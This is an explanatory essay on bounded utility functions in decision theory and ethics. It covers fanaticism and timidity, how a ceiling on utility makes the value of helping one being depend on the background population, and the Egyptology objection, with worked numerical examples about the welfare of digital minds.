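# Bounded Utility, Background Populations and the Welfare of Digital Minds

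## What is a bounded utility function, and why would anyone adopt one?

A utility function assigns a number to every way the world might turn out, and decision theorists use it to compare options whose results are uncertain. A bounded utility function never rises above a fixed ceiling, however good the world becomes. The idea is orthodox among decision theorists but contentious in ethics, because under a ceiling each further good life must eventually add less utility than earlier ones did. The dispute matters to anyone who thinks that computers may one day run minds with lives of their own, perhaps far more of them than there have ever been humans.

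Suppose a donor can give $2,000 to one of two charities. The first distributes bednets and would use the donation to prevent one death from malaria. The second funds research into an exotic kind of computer hardware. The research will almost certainly come to nothing, but there is a one in 10<sup>15</sup> chance that the donation leads to 10<sup>20</sup> digital minds living good lives on that hardware. Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* presents a version with a tiny chance of infinitely many blissful lives and calls it Dyson's Wager, after the physicist Freeman Dyson, who first proposed the hardware.

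On average, the research yields 10<sup>5</sup> good lives and the bednets yield one. So a donor who goes by averages funds the research, which is almost certain to fail, and lets someone die of malaria. Wilkinson defends that choice but admits that it seems intuitively wrong. People who side with the intuition usually adopt a bounded utility function.

### Welfare, value and utility

Welfare, value and utility are different quantities. Welfare is how well a being's life goes for that being. We take one good life as the unit and write W for the total over everyone who ever exists. Value is how good the world is overall. For a total utilitarian, value is proportional to W, so saving two equally good lives does twice as much good as saving one. An egalitarian would also consider how the welfare is spread. Utility, in decision theory, is the number whose probability-weighted average a decision-maker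 maximises. It does not mean welfare, and it need not be proportional to value. The word has other meanings, as *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) points out, and in discussions of utilitarianism it often just means welfare.

An agent who follows expected utility theory multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability, adds up the results, and picks the option with the highest sum:

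EU = p₁u(W₁) + p₂u(W₂) + …

Kosonen's *Expected Value Fanaticism* shows where this leads if utility is the number of lives saved. Charity A saves one person for certain. Charity B has a 1% chance of saving 1,000 people, Charity C a 0.1% chance of saving 10,000, and so on down to Charity Z, with a 10<sup>−26</sup> chance of saving 10<sup>27</sup>. From B onwards each charity saves ten lives in expectation, so by this measure Z is exactly as good as B and ten times as good as A.

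Fanaticism is the claim that for any sure good, however large, and any probability above zero, however small, there is a good large enough that getting it with that probability is better than the sure good. *On two arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell 2021) also includes the corresponding claim about bad outcomes, that for every bad outcome, some tiny chance of an extreme disaster is worse.

### The devil at the deathbed

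Rejecting fanaticism is harder than it looks. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine a person on their deathbed who holds a ticket good for one more happy year. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten happy years with probability 0.999, and otherwise nothing. That seems a good trade. The next ticket gives 100 years with probability 0.999², and each further trade also multiplies the happy years by ten and cuts the probability by 0.1%. After 50,000 trades, the person holds a ticket for 10<sup>50,000</sup> years whose chance of working is below one in 10<sup>21</sup>, and dies that same night. Kosonen notes that the person could have stopped at a ticket for ten billion happy years with a probability above 99%.

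Each trade looks like an improvement, but making all of them seems mad. Beckstead and Thomas use this story to prove that any theory for ranking uncertain prospects must have at least one of three unattractive properties.

- Recklessness, which is their name for fanaticism: for any finite payoff x and any positive probability p, there is a finite payoff y such that y with probability p is better than x for sure.
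- Timidity: take any standard you like for when two probabilities count as close. There is then some payoff x, and some pair of close probabilities p > q, such that x with probability p is no worse than any finite payoff whatever with probability q.
- Non-transitivity: there are prospects A, B and C such that A is better than B and B is better than C, yet A is not better than C.

The proof that a theory must be timid or reckless starts with a payoff x that is certain. If the theory is not timid, then for every slight cut in probability there is a bigger payoff that more than makes up for it. A finite number of slight cuts can lower the probability from 1 to any positive number p. If betterness is transitive, the last prospect is better than the first, and since this holds for any x and any positive p, the theory is reckless.

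Some philosophers give up transitivity in response to such chains, but most regard that as a last resort, and Beckstead and Thomas set it aside. That leaves timidity and recklessness. Timidity may seem acceptable when only one's own lifespan is at stake, since years beyond the first hundred thousand might matter little. In *Summary*, Francis changes the tickets so that each saves ten times as many lives as the one before. Someone who declines the next ticket then gives up an almost tenfold gain in expected lives saved to avoid a 0.1% cut in the odds. Francis finds this moral timidity "really hard to accept".

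### Why digital minds make the problem pressing

A digital mind is a being that runs on computer hardware and has welfare. It might be an AI system or an emulated brain, a simulation of a biological brain detailed enough to do what the original does. Whether such beings are possible is an open question. For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 researchers and forecasters, defining a digital mind as any computer system with a capacity for subjective experience. The median estimates were 90% that digital minds are possible in principle and 65% that someone will create one by 2100. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably overrepresents people who already take the subject seriously.

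*Why digital minds could be a big deal*, a post on the Substack Meditations on Digital Minds, gives a probability of about 70% that AI systems could matter morally for their own sake. It sets out the main argument for this possibility, which is that human experience seems to vary with what the brain's parts do, and hardly at all with biological details that don't affect what those parts do. Computers can realise a very wide range of functional organisations, so they can probably realise the ones that give rise to experience. The neuroscientist Anil Seth disagrees. In a prize-winning essay, summarised in Digital Minds Newsletter's *The Vatican, AI Legal Personhood, and Claude’s Constitution*, he argues that consciousness is a property of living systems and that real artificial consciousness is unlikely.

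None of these probabilities is tiny. A person can act on a 10% chance that a system is conscious without being a fanatic, just as they can act on a 10% chance of rain. But the probability can become tiny when small factors multiply, such as a sceptic's low credence that any computer could feel anything and the minute chance that one donation or one vote changes what happens to such beings. The number of beings affected could still be enormous. It has no obvious natural limit, since anyone who can run one digital mind can copy it as often as the hardware allows. A similar problem arises in the philosophical puzzle known as Pascal's mugging, where a stranger demands money and promises to help some absurd number of people by magic, raising the number until the victim's expected utility calculation favours paying. The stranger has to invent that number, but copying could actually produce very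 large numbers of digital minds.

People do make this argument in earnest. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *digital minds are most of what matters*, argues that even readers who think digital minds are unlikely to exist should accept the conclusion, because next to the expected welfare of digital minds "all other welfare is a rounding error". Sebo, in *The Rebugnant Conclusion*, coins the phrase "Pascal's bugging" for a parallel worry about vast populations of small animals, and discusses AI systems alongside them. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2025), in *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, accept that humanity deserves "radical deprioritization" if certain ethical principles are correct. Some readers will take that as a reason to reject the principles.

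### Putting a ceiling on utility

Within expected utility theory, an agent is fanatical if and only if their utility function has no upper bound. If utility is unbounded, then for any sure payoff x and any probability p above zero, some payoff y has a utility greater than u(x)/p, so y with probability p has a higher expected utility than x for sure. If utility is bounded, a gamble with probability p of success has an expected utility of at most p times the bound, which is less than u(x) when p is small enough. An expected utility maximiser who wants to avoid fanaticism therefore has to accept a bound, which makes them timid.

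A simple function with the right shape is

u(W) = W / (K + |W|)

where K is the half-way level, the total welfare at which utility reaches half its ceiling. The ceiling is 1 and, because a world can contain more suffering than happiness, there is a floor at −1. The function meets the conditions that Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, derives for any bounded utility based on total welfare: it rises everywhere, and it flattens out at both ends.

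| Total welfare W | Utility u(W) | Room left below the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| K | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10K | 0.909 | 0.091 |
| 100K | 0.990 | 0.010 |

The same curve can describe a person's attitude to years of their own life, so it can be applied to the deathbed case. Suppose W is the number of happy years and K is 100 years. The first five trades each raise expected utility, and they leave the person with a 99.5% chance of 100,000 years, which has a utility just above 0.999. Any further trade multiplies the probability by 0.999, and no payoff has a utility as high as 1, so the next trade must be worse however many years the devil offers. Refusing it is timid in exactly the sense defined, and it stops the person from continuing to trade until death is almost certain.

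Suppose for now that the donor's world is otherwise empty, so that W starts at zero, and let K be 10<sup>12</sup> good lives. The bednets then have a utility of about 10<sup>−12</sup>. The research has one chance in 10<sup>15</sup> of a utility very close to 1, so its expected utility is about 10<sup>−15</sup>. The bednets now have a thousandfold advantage, whereas the research previously had a hundred-thousandfold one.

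The result depends on K, which the argument so far does not fix. Saving one life for sure has a utility of 1/(K + 1), and a long shot with probability p can never be worth more than p, so the sure rescue is better whenever p is below 1/(K + 1), no matter how many minds are at stake. If K is 10<sup>12</sup>, that threshold is about one in a trillion. If K is 10<sup>20</sup>, the research is again better than saving the person with malaria, by a factor of about 50,000. Kosonen warns that an agent with a very high cap can still reach verdicts that look fanatical, even though it technically avoids fanaticism.

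Decision theorists have another reason for bounds. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy four conditions acts as if maximising expected utility. One of these conditions, continuity, requires that if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, then some gamble between X and Z is worse than Y and another is better than Y. Unbounded utilities violate continuity once prospects may have infinitely many possible outcomes. In the St Petersburg game, someone tosses a coin until it lands heads and receives 2<sup>n</sup> units of utility if that takes n tosses. Each possible length of the game adds 1 to the expected utility, so the total is infinite. Any gamble that includes a chance of playing the game, however small, also has infinite expected utility, so it is better than any Y whose expected utility is finite. Kosonen concludes that the standard axioms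 require a bound. *Evaluating the Infinite* reports that many decision theorists have reached the same conclusion, and notes that accepting it means giving up the view that an extra happy life has the same positive value however many others there are.

Besides bounding utility, the best-known way to be timid is to ignore outcomes whose probability falls below some threshold, an idea that goes back to Nicolaus Bernoulli in 1714. Beckstead and Thomas consider the usual formulation fatally flawed, because if outcomes are described finely enough, every one of them has a probability below the threshold. They construct a repaired version that discounts only the extreme ends of a distribution, but it oddly implies that creating 10<sup>80</sup> lives with a probability just below the threshold is no better than creating a single life with a probability just above it. A bounded utility function has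 no such abrupt cutoff and is consistent with expected utility theory.

### A limit on goodness, or a dislike of risk

The formula does not specify what the ceiling means. On one interpretation it is a limit on value, so a world with 100K good lives is nearly as good as a world can be, and further lives, however happy, hardly improve it. Beckstead and Thomas regard this as perhaps the most natural explanation of timidity, but they do not believe it. They grant that extra years within a single life might have bounded value, a view they trace to Bernard Williams, but they are sceptical even of that. They find a lower limit even less credible, because further years of bad life do not seem to become any less bad. A total utilitarian cannot accept any limit on value.

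A total utilitarian can accept a bounded utility function if the bound reflects an attitude to risk. Someone is risk-averse, in the usual technical sense, if they prefer saving ten lives for sure to an even chance of saving nine or eleven. Expected utility theorists represent this preference with a utility function that flattens as the payoff grows. A function can flatten without having a ceiling, as the square root of total welfare does, so a bound amounts to extreme risk aversion. Kosonen calls the combination of totalism and bounded utility Bounded Expected Totalism. It ranks outcomes by their total welfare, and uncertain prospects by the expectation of a bounded function of that total. On this view the last life is as good as the first, but a chance of adding it to an already enormous total carries very little weight.

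Both interpretations rank options the same way when there is no uncertainty. Utility always rises with W, so more welfare for certain is always better than less, and the bound affects the ranking only when outcomes are uncertain. Some philosophers doubt that there is any real difference between the interpretations. John Broome has suggested that claims about *how much* better one outcome is than another get their meaning from how we weigh outcomes against each other in gambles. If that is right, a limit on value and a strong enough aversion to risk are the same thing described in two ways.

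If Broome is wrong and they do differ, the appeal to risk has other difficulties. Lara Buchak's risk-weighted theory, a leading rival to the standard account, represents attitudes to risk with a separate function that adjusts the probabilities. Beckstead and Thomas show that an agent with this function is still reckless unless utility is also bounded, and that risk aversion can no longer explain that bound. They also give a simple example. Option A gives 10<sup>10</sup> happy years if a fair coin lands heads and an hour of misery if it lands tails. Option B gives 10<sup>80</sup> happy years on heads, and an hour and one second of misery on tails. If 10<sup>10</sup> happy years are already close enough to the upper bound on utility, A counts as better. The probabilities here are one half, far from the tiny ones that made a bound attractive.

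Kosonen raises a different objection. In the running formula, let K be 10<sup>12</sup> again, and suppose that only 10<sup>12</sup> people will ever live. A safe policy gives each of them a welfare of 1. A risky policy gives everyone 2.2 if a single coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If the best prospect for a person is the one with the highest expected welfare, the risky policy is better for everyone, by 1.1 to 1. But its expected utility is half of 0.6875, or about 0.34, while that of the safe policy is 0.5. The bounded view therefore favours the policy that is worse in prospect for everyone. This is awkward for utilitarians, who often argue against their rivals from the principle that a policy is better if it is better in prospect for everyone. Kosonen adds that people who ignore small probabilities also violate this principle, so it gives no reason to prefer their approach to a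 bound.

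## How does a bound make the value of helping one being depend on all the others?

The comparison between bednets and exotic hardware assumed that nobody else existed, but a great many beings have lived or will live whatever the donor does. These beings are the background population, and the foreground is the part of the population that differs between the options. If utility is proportional to total welfare, a decision-maker can ignore the background, because a good life adds the same amount whatever the total is. If utility has a ceiling, a good life adds less when the total is already high.

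### How fast the gain shrinks

The marginal value of welfare is the utility gained by adding one more unit, given all the welfare there already is. One unit is tiny next to K, so the slope of the utility curve gives the marginal value almost exactly. When W is positive, the running formula is W / (K + W), and its slope is

u′(W) = [(K + W) − W] / (K + W)² = K / (K + W)²

When W is negative, the same calculation gives K / (K − W)². One expression covers both cases:

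marginal value = K / (K + |W|)²

In an empty world, the marginal value equals 1/K. Once the background is many times larger than K, it falls with the square of the background, so ten times as many good lives elsewhere make the next one count for about a hundredth as much. With K at 10<sup>12</sup>, the figures are as follows.

| Background welfare | Utility added by one more good life | Compared with an empty world |
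|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10<sup>−12</sup> | 100% |
| 10<sup>12</sup> | 2.5 × 10<sup>−13</sup> | 25% |
| 10<sup>13</sup> | 8.3 × 10<sup>−15</sup> | 0.8% |
| 10<sup>14</sup> | 9.8 × 10<sup>−17</sup> | 0.01% |
| 10<sup>15</sup> | 1.0 × 10<sup>−18</sup> | 0.0001% |

W is a sum over everyone, regardless of who they are or where and when they live. A trillion good lives in a galaxy that died long ago therefore lower the marginal value of helping one being exactly as much as a trillion good lives next century.

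The value of helping one being depends on all the others because Bounded Expected Totalism adds up everyone's welfare and then flattens the total. Kosonen compares this with prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to the worse off by applying a flattening function to each person's welfare and then adding up the results. Under prioritarianism, what one person's extra welfare contributes never depends on how strangers are doing. However, this method gives no bound, because the sum keeps growing as the population grows.

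### Gains, sure outcomes and gambles

A fall in marginal value by a factor of a million may change no decision, because units of utility have no fixed size. Chudziak (2013) explains in *Utility functions invariant with respect to some classes of transformations* that two utility functions represent the same preferences over lotteries if and only if one is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. If the background shrinks every gain by the same factor, the agent therefore makes the same choices as before.

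The size of the gain does matter when an agent weighs total welfare against something outside the formula. Suppose the donor places a fixed utility of 10<sup>−13</sup> on keeping the $2,000, apart from the money's effect on W. In an empty world, saving a life adds 10<sup>−12</sup>, so the donor gives. Against a background of 10<sup>13</sup> good lives, saving the same life adds only 8.3 × 10<sup>−15</sup>, so the donor keeps the money. If the donor's loss were only a loss of welfare, and so part of W, the background would shrink the loss and the benefit together, and the donor would give in both cases.

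How bad this is depends on what the bound represents. If it is a limit on value, saving a life does less good when the universe is already full of good lives, and Beckstead and Thomas observe that an agent close enough to the bound "can achieve only trivial improvements". If the bound represents an attitude to risk, saving the life is worth the same however many other good lives there are, and the small gain in utility reflects only how much the agent would risk for a chance of saving it.

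When outcomes are certain, the background does not affect their ranking, because utility always rises with W. Under some rival theories, it can. Average utilitarianism ranks worlds by average welfare, so adding someone with a welfare of 5 makes the world better if everyone else averages 4 and worse if everyone else averages 6. The background can also change the ranking under variable value views, which lie between average and total utilitarianism, although *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* shows that many non-additive views agree with an additive one under certain circumstances.

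Gambles are different. Suppose the choice is between a payoff s for sure and a larger payoff g with probability p, on top of a background B. The gamble is better if

p × [u(B + g) − u(B)] > u(B + s) − u(B)

The ranking here depends on how many times larger the utility gain from g is than the gain from s. That ratio depends on how sharply the curve bends between B and B + g, and the running formula bends much more sharply near zero than far out. The background can therefore reverse the ranking whenever an agent has to trade the size of a payoff against its probability. When there is no such trade-off, the ranking is the same against any fixed background. For example, a 6% chance of some number of good lives is always better than a 5% chance of the same number.

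### A sure thing against a 5% chance

Suppose a society must choose between two plans. The sure plan secures 10<sup>11</sup> good human lives. The gamble has a 5% chance of producing 10<sup>14</sup> digital minds with good lives, and otherwise produces nothing. In expectation, the gamble yields 5 × 10<sup>12</sup> good lives, fifty times as many as the sure plan. K is 10<sup>12</sup> again.

With no background, the sure plan has a utility of 0.1/1.1, or 0.091. The digital minds would bring utility to 0.990, so a 5% chance of creating them has an expected utility of 0.050. The sure plan is therefore better on the bounded view. Although 10<sup>14</sup> lives are a thousand times as many as 10<sup>11</sup>, they yield only about eleven times the utility, because they bring it close to its upper bound.

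If 10<sup>15</sup> good lives exist elsewhere whatever the society does, utility is already 0.999 before anyone chooses, and either plan can add very little. But 10<sup>14</sup> further lives now add about 909 times as much utility as 10<sup>11</sup> do, because the curve is nearly straight over that range. The gamble's expected gain in utility is therefore about 45 times that of the other plan.

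| Background welfare | Gain from the sure plan | Expected gain from the gamble | Gamble's gain divided by sure plan's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.091 | 0.050 | 0.54 |
| 10<sup>12</sup> | 0.0238 | 0.0245 | 1.03 |
| 10<sup>13</sup> | 0.00082 | 0.0041 | 5.0 |
| 10<sup>14</sup> | 9.8 × 10<sup>−6</sup> | 2.5 × 10<sup>−4</sup> | 25 |
| 10<sup>15</sup> | 1.0 × 10<sup>−7</sup> | 4.5 × 10<sup>−6</sup> | 45 |

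The ranking reverses at a background of about 9.4 × 10<sup>11</sup>, just below K. As the background grows further relative to the foreground, the ratio rises towards 50 to 1, the ratio of expected welfare. In an empty world, the society should take the gamble only if its chance of success is above 9.2%, but with 10<sup>15</sup> good lives in the background, 0.11% is enough. Someone who maximised expected welfare would require 0.1%.

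A little algebra explains the pattern. When B is positive, adding b good lives to it raises utility by

u(B + b) − u(B) = K / (K + B) × b / ((K + B) + b)

The factor K / (K + B) is the same for every option, so it doesn't affect how they rank. Without it, the formula is the original one with K + B in place of K. In a choice between gains, a background of B good lives therefore has the same effect as raising the half-way level from K to K + B.

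This weakens the protection against fanaticism that made a bound attractive. A sure rescue beats any long shot whose probability is below a certain threshold, and a background of 10<sup>15</sup> lowers that threshold from about one in a trillion to about one in 10<sup>15</sup>, which is the hardware research's chance of success. The bednets lose their thousandfold advantage, and the two charities are almost exactly equal in value.

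The society in the example also knows exactly how large the background is. Suppose instead that it thinks the background might be zero or 10<sup>15</sup>. If the background is zero, the sure plan is better by 0.041. If it is 10<sup>15</sup>, the gamble is better by only 0.0000044. Averaged over the two possibilities, the sure plan is better unless the chance of a zero background is below about one in 9,300. Under the running formula, an uncertain agent therefore gives far more weight to the possibility that the universe is nearly empty than that it is full, because gains are much larger in an empty universe.

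### The exponential exception

A ceiling alone does not make rankings depend on a known background. Consider the function

u(W) = 1 − exp(−W/K)

This also has a ceiling of 1. K still sets the scale, although utility now reaches half its ceiling at about 0.69K. Adding b good lives to a background B gives

u(B + b) − u(B) = exp(−B/K) × [1 − exp(−b/K)]

The background enters only through the factor exp(−B/K), which multiplies every gain equally. In an empty world, the sure plan gains 0.095 and the gamble 0.050. A background of 10<sup>12</sup> multiplies both gains by 0.37. A background of 10<sup>15</sup> multiplies both by about 5 × 10<sup>−435</sup>, but the sure plan's gain is still 1.9 times the gamble's. If the society doesn't know the background, but it is statistically independent of how the plans turn out, the average of exp(−B/K) replaces the single factor and the ranking doesn't change.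 The gamble would need a 9.5% chance of success to match the sure plan, whatever the background.

Economists encountered this property when studying whether a person's willingness to take a given bet depends on their existing wealth. *Risk aversion in the small and in the large* (Pratt, 1964; reprinted 2013) introduced a local measure of risk aversion, written in modern notation as −u″/u′. For the running formula with positive W, this measure equals 2/(K + W), so the agent becomes less cautious as the background grows. The measure is constant at 1/K for the exponential function and at zero for a linear function.

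Johann Pfanzagl had shown in 1959 how rare a constant attitude to risk is. In Chudziak's statement of the theorem, a continuous utility function ranks all lotteries the same way after every possible shift in the starting point if and only if it is linear or exponential. The reasoning is short if u has a slope everywhere. Because functions represent the same preferences only if one is a rescaled copy of the other, rankings survive a shift of size t only if

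u(x + t) = k(t) u(x) + l(t)

where k(t) is positive and neither k(t) nor l(t) depends on x. Taking slopes on both sides gives u′(x + t) = k(t) u′(x). So moving up by t multiplies the slope by the same factor wherever one starts, and for a function to behave like that, its slope must be proportional to exp(ct) for some constant c. If c is zero, the function is a straight line. If c is negative, the function has a ceiling but falls without limit on the other side, and if c is positive, it has a floor but no ceiling. No value of c gives both.

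A utility function with both a ceiling and a floor must therefore rank some gambles differently against different backgrounds. *Constant Exchange Risk Properties* replaces the requirement that rankings not depend on the background with a more general one. This admits four further functions, including the quadratic and the sum of two exponentials, but none of them is bounded on both sides either.

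In a close parallel, many welfare economists find it plausible that how well off the dead were should not affect which policy is better for the living. Fleurbaey and Zuber (2012), in *Inequality aversion and separability in social risk evaluation*, impose this condition, which they call "independence of the utilities of the dead", on a broad class of ways to rank risky social prospects. Only the utilitarian ones and those with a special multiplicative form satisfy it. For example, exp(−W/K) is a product with one factor for each being, so the factors for the dead multiply every option equally and drop out of the comparison.

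The exponential function has no floor, which makes it fanatical about disasters. With K at 10<sup>12</sup>, a total of −10<sup>14</sup> has a utility of about −2.7 × 10<sup>43</sup>. A prospect that almost certainly leads to a world near the ceiling, but has a one in 10<sup>43</sup> chance of that disaster, is then worse than an empty world. Splicing two exponentials together at zero adds a floor, because the curve then flattens out in both directions. The rankings this function gives stay fixed as long as every possible total is positive. They change when gains or losses could carry the total across zero, or when the whole range of totals moves from positive to negative, which matters if most minds are suffering.

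The exception also fails if the background is correlated with the outcome of the gamble. Beckstead and Thomas prove that every timid theory, and so every utility function with a ceiling, has strange implications in some such case. For example, with the exponential function and K at 10<sup>12</sup>, there could be an event in which 2.8 × 10<sup>13</sup> good lives will exist in another galaxy, beyond anyone's influence. In that same event, a local project would create more than a trillion times that many good lives here. A rival project would create just 2.8 × 10<sup>13</sup> lives here, in a different event that is a trillion times less likely and in which the other galaxy stays empty. The local project succeeds only when the distant lives exist, and their existence multiplies its gain in utility by exp(−28), or about 7 × 10<sup>−13</sup>. The rival project therefore has the higher expected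 utility, by about 1.4 to 1, even though it is far less likely to succeed and would create far fewer lives.

Correlations of this kind could easily arise with digital minds. If computers can't have experiences, a project to create digital minds will fail here, as similar projects have everywhere else. If computers can have experiences, other civilisations may already have created enormous numbers of digital minds. The project would therefore tend to succeed in the worlds where the background population is largest and each additional life adds the least value.

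### Prospects that are better for no one

The policy that stakes everyone's welfare on a single coin toss showed that a bounded view can violate ex ante Pareto, the principle that one prospect is better overall than another if it is at least as good for everyone and better for someone. That example assumed that the best prospect for a person is the one with the highest expected welfare. A defender of bounds might reject this assumption, arguing that people have reason to be cautious about their own welfare and that a bounded view merely reflects that caution.

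Kosonen answers this defence with a case about a woman called Alice. She can play safe and get a welfare of 1 for sure, or gamble on a fair coin and get 2.2 on heads and 0 on tails. Suppose the running formula, with K at 10<sup>12</sup>, describes exactly how cautious she should be about her own welfare. If she is the only person who exists, an option is better overall exactly when it is better for her, because the bounded view applies the same function to the same number. The curve is practically straight over so short a range, so the gamble is better both for her and overall.

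The result changes if there are also 10<sup>12</sup> other people, who will have good lives if the coin lands heads and neutral lives if it lands tails, whatever Alice does. On heads the total is now about K, where marginal value is a quarter of what it is in an empty world. Her possible gain of 1.2 on heads therefore counts as much as a gain of 0.3 would on tails, where her possible loss of 1 has its full weight. On the bounded view, it is now better that she play safe, even though this is worse for her and makes no difference to anyone else. The exponential function leads to the same result, since it shrinks her gain on heads to the equivalent of 0.44.

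The conflict can also arise when the coin has no connection to the fortunes of strangers. Kosonen describes a sad Alice in a happy world. Suppose that Alice's own utility at welfare w is w / (10 + |w|), that her welfare is −10, and that she could take an even chance of gaining or losing 5. Her utility function has a floor, so further misery lowers her utility by less and less. The gamble is therefore better for her, with an expected utility of about −0.47 compared with −0.5 if she declines. But if the world as a whole contains 10<sup>12</sup> units of welfare, a loss of 5 lowers social utility by more than a gain of 5 raises it, so the bounded view ranks the sure option higher. If Alice is happy and the world is sad, the bounded view can instead favour a gamble that is bad for her.

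A general argument from Kosonen shows that neither case relies on special features of the running formula. Compare an even chance of gaining or losing some fixed amount of welfare with no change. If a view rated the gamble at least as good as no change at every background, each equal step up in welfare would add at least as much utility as the step before. Enough steps would then exceed any ceiling. If the view instead rated no change at least as good at every background, each equal step down would remove at least as much utility as the step before, so the view could have no floor. A view with both a ceiling and a floor must therefore favour the gamble at some totals and no change at others. But if Alice's own welfare stays the same and only other people's varies, which option is better for her cannot change. The view must therefore rank the options against her interests at some background.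 If the two options are equally good for her, a slight improvement to the one the view rejects makes it strictly better for her without changing the view's ranking.

Kosonen connects this with a theorem that John Harsanyi published in 1955. Suppose that expected utility theory governs both what is better for each person and what is better overall, and that ex ante Pareto holds. Harsanyi proved that overall utility must then be a weighted sum of individual utilities. If each person has equal weight and the population has no limit, the sum has no limit either, so a bounded view that keeps expected utility theory must give up ex ante Pareto. This loss is serious for utilitarians, who count Harsanyi's theorem among the best arguments for their theory. Average utilitarianism avoids the problem, since an average of bounded individual utilities is itself bounded, but the background population then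 affects even the ranking of outcomes that involve no risk.

Some violations are easier to defend than others. Kosonen has an example with two people that can be scaled up to two groups of 10<sup>12</sup> each. Under one policy, a coin toss gives both groups good lives or both neutral lives. Under the other, exactly one group gets good lives, and the coin decides which. Each person has an even chance of a good life either way, so the policies are equally good for everyone, but the bounded view prefers the policy that splits the groups, by 0.5 to 0.33. That policy guarantees that a trillion people flourish, and a planner might reasonably give something up for such a guarantee. The case of Alice and the 10<sup>12</sup> strangers is harder to defend. Alice gives up a better prospect and the strangers get nothing in return, because their lives are neutral on tails whatever she does. This is true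 even if, as a defender could argue, welfare matters more on tails because so little of it exists then.

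## What is the Egyptology objection to bounded utility?

The Egyptology objection starts from the premise that how well people lived in ancient Egypt makes no difference to what anyone should do today. Under a bounded utility function it can make a difference, because the ancient Egyptians are part of the background population, as are any beings in distant galaxies. Critics conclude that we should reject the bound.

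The objection predates the debate about bounded utility, and *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies* (Tarsney, Geruso and Spears, 2023) credits it to a 1981 article by the philosopher Jeff McMahan, who aimed it at average utilitarianism. That view ranks worlds by average welfare, so it implies that whether a couple should have a child depends on how many people lived in the Stone Age and how happy they were. Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) moved the example to ancient Egypt, which gave the objection its name.

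The philosopher Kalle Grill tried to defend the average view by averaging within each generation and then adding up the averages, so that the long dead don't affect present choices. Tarsney and colleagues reply that, on this view, an ancient Mesoamerican deciding whether to have a child would still have had to consider the Egyptians of her own day, whom she could never have reached or even heard of. The Egyptians seem irrelevant to her mainly because they have no connection with her, rather than because of when they lived.

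### From averages to ceilings

Beckstead (2013), in *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, used the objection against views that cap the value of good periods of history. In one example, world leaders decide that a system for deflecting asteroids is well worth building, mostly for the sake of future generations. Scientists then discover that people from an inaccessible region of spacetime planted life on Earth, and that a great many of those people had wonderful lives. The leaders conclude that the universe already contains so much value that the system matters much less than they had thought. In a companion case, the discovery is of flourishing civilisations about 10<sup>1000</sup> light years away. Beckstead grants that some people would care slightly less about asteroids after learning that humanity is not alone, but thinks very few would care much, much less.

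Beckstead and Thomas make the same point about poverty. They find it implausible that greatly improving the hundreds of millions of lives now spent in extreme poverty would have only trivial value just because many great things happened in remote galaxies long ago. In the running formula, with K at 10<sup>12</sup>, an improvement worth 250 million good lives adds 0.00025 to utility in an otherwise empty world. Against a background of 10<sup>15</sup> good lives, it adds a millionth as much.

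A defender can answer that, if the asteroid system's costs are also losses of welfare, the background shrinks them too, and under the running formula it shrinks them more than the benefits. Suppose the system costs as much welfare as a million good lives contain and has a one-in-a-million chance of saving 10<sup>14</sup> future lives. In an otherwise empty world, the expected benefit is about 1% less than the cost. Once the leaders learn of 10<sup>15</sup> good lives elsewhere, the expected benefit is about 91 times the cost, so they should be keener to build the system, which is the opposite of what they conclude in Beckstead's story. But the decision still depends on distant lives.

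Beckstead considers a related reply, that a larger universe scales down the value of every option equally and so leaves comparisons unchanged. But many moral views let people give some extra weight to their own interests. If a larger universe shrinks the good someone can do for others but not the importance of their own well-being, they might be permitted to ignore the poor in a large universe when doing so would be wrong in a small one. The defender could say that the importance of our own interests shrinks too, but Beckstead thinks it would be a mistake for someone who learned about distant galaxies to decide that they had less reason to live.

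Someone who treats the bound as an attitude to risk can answer the poverty case better, by saying that lifting people out of poverty does as much good as ever. But Beckstead and Thomas have another argument, which applies whether the bound is an attitude to risk or a limit on value.

### A trillion times more lives at a trillion times the probability

Their argument compares three prospects. Here p and q are the probabilities of two events that cannot both happen, and n and N are numbers of good lives.

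| Prospect | Event with probability p | Event with probability q | Neither event |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | n lives | 0 | 0 |
| B | n lives | n lives | 0 |
| C | n + N lives | 0 | 0 |

We can first ignore where the lives are. B gives n lives with probability p + q, and C gives n + N lives with the slightly lower probability p. Timidity applies however small a loss of probability must be to count as slight. So on a timid view, there must be a case in which q is less than a trillionth of p and C is no better than B, even if N is a trillion times n.

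Now suppose that the n lives in the column for p would exist in another galaxy, with probability p whatever we do. A is then what happens if we do nothing. Compared with A, choosing B creates n lives with probability q, and choosing C creates N lives with probability p. C creates a trillion times as many lives as B, with more than a trillion times the probability, so C seems obviously better. But moving lives to another galaxy doesn't change the totals in the table, so a view on which only totals matter still implies that C is not better.

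In the running formula, B's expected gain over A is q × n / (K + n). C's expected gain is always less than p × K / (K + n), because K / (K + n) is all the room left below the ceiling once the n distant lives exist. So B is better than C, however large N is, whenever

n / K ≥ p / q

Let K be 10<sup>12</sup>, n be 10<sup>25</sup>, N be 10<sup>37</sup>, p be 10% and q be 10<sup>−13</sup>. B's expected gain is about 10<sup>−13</sup> and C's is about 10<sup>−14</sup>. B is better by a factor of ten, even though C offers a trillion times as many lives at a trillion times the probability. This is because C's lives would arrive only in a universe that already held 10<sup>25</sup> good lives, while B's would arrive only in an otherwise empty one.

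This is the general argument behind the case of the two rival projects that posed a problem for the exponential function. Beckstead and Thomas add that distance only makes the example more vivid. It would still be strange for the n lives to have such an effect if they were nearby but equally beyond our influence.

### Are unaffected events always irrelevant?

We can set out the Egyptology objection as an argument with three premises.

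1. Events that are the same whatever we choose are irrelevant to which of two outcomes is better.
2. They are also irrelevant to which of two gambles is better.
3. A bounded utility function makes the ranking of gambles depend on such events, to a degree that we cannot overlook.

If all three are true, we should reject bounded utility functions, at least those that apply to the total welfare of the whole universe.

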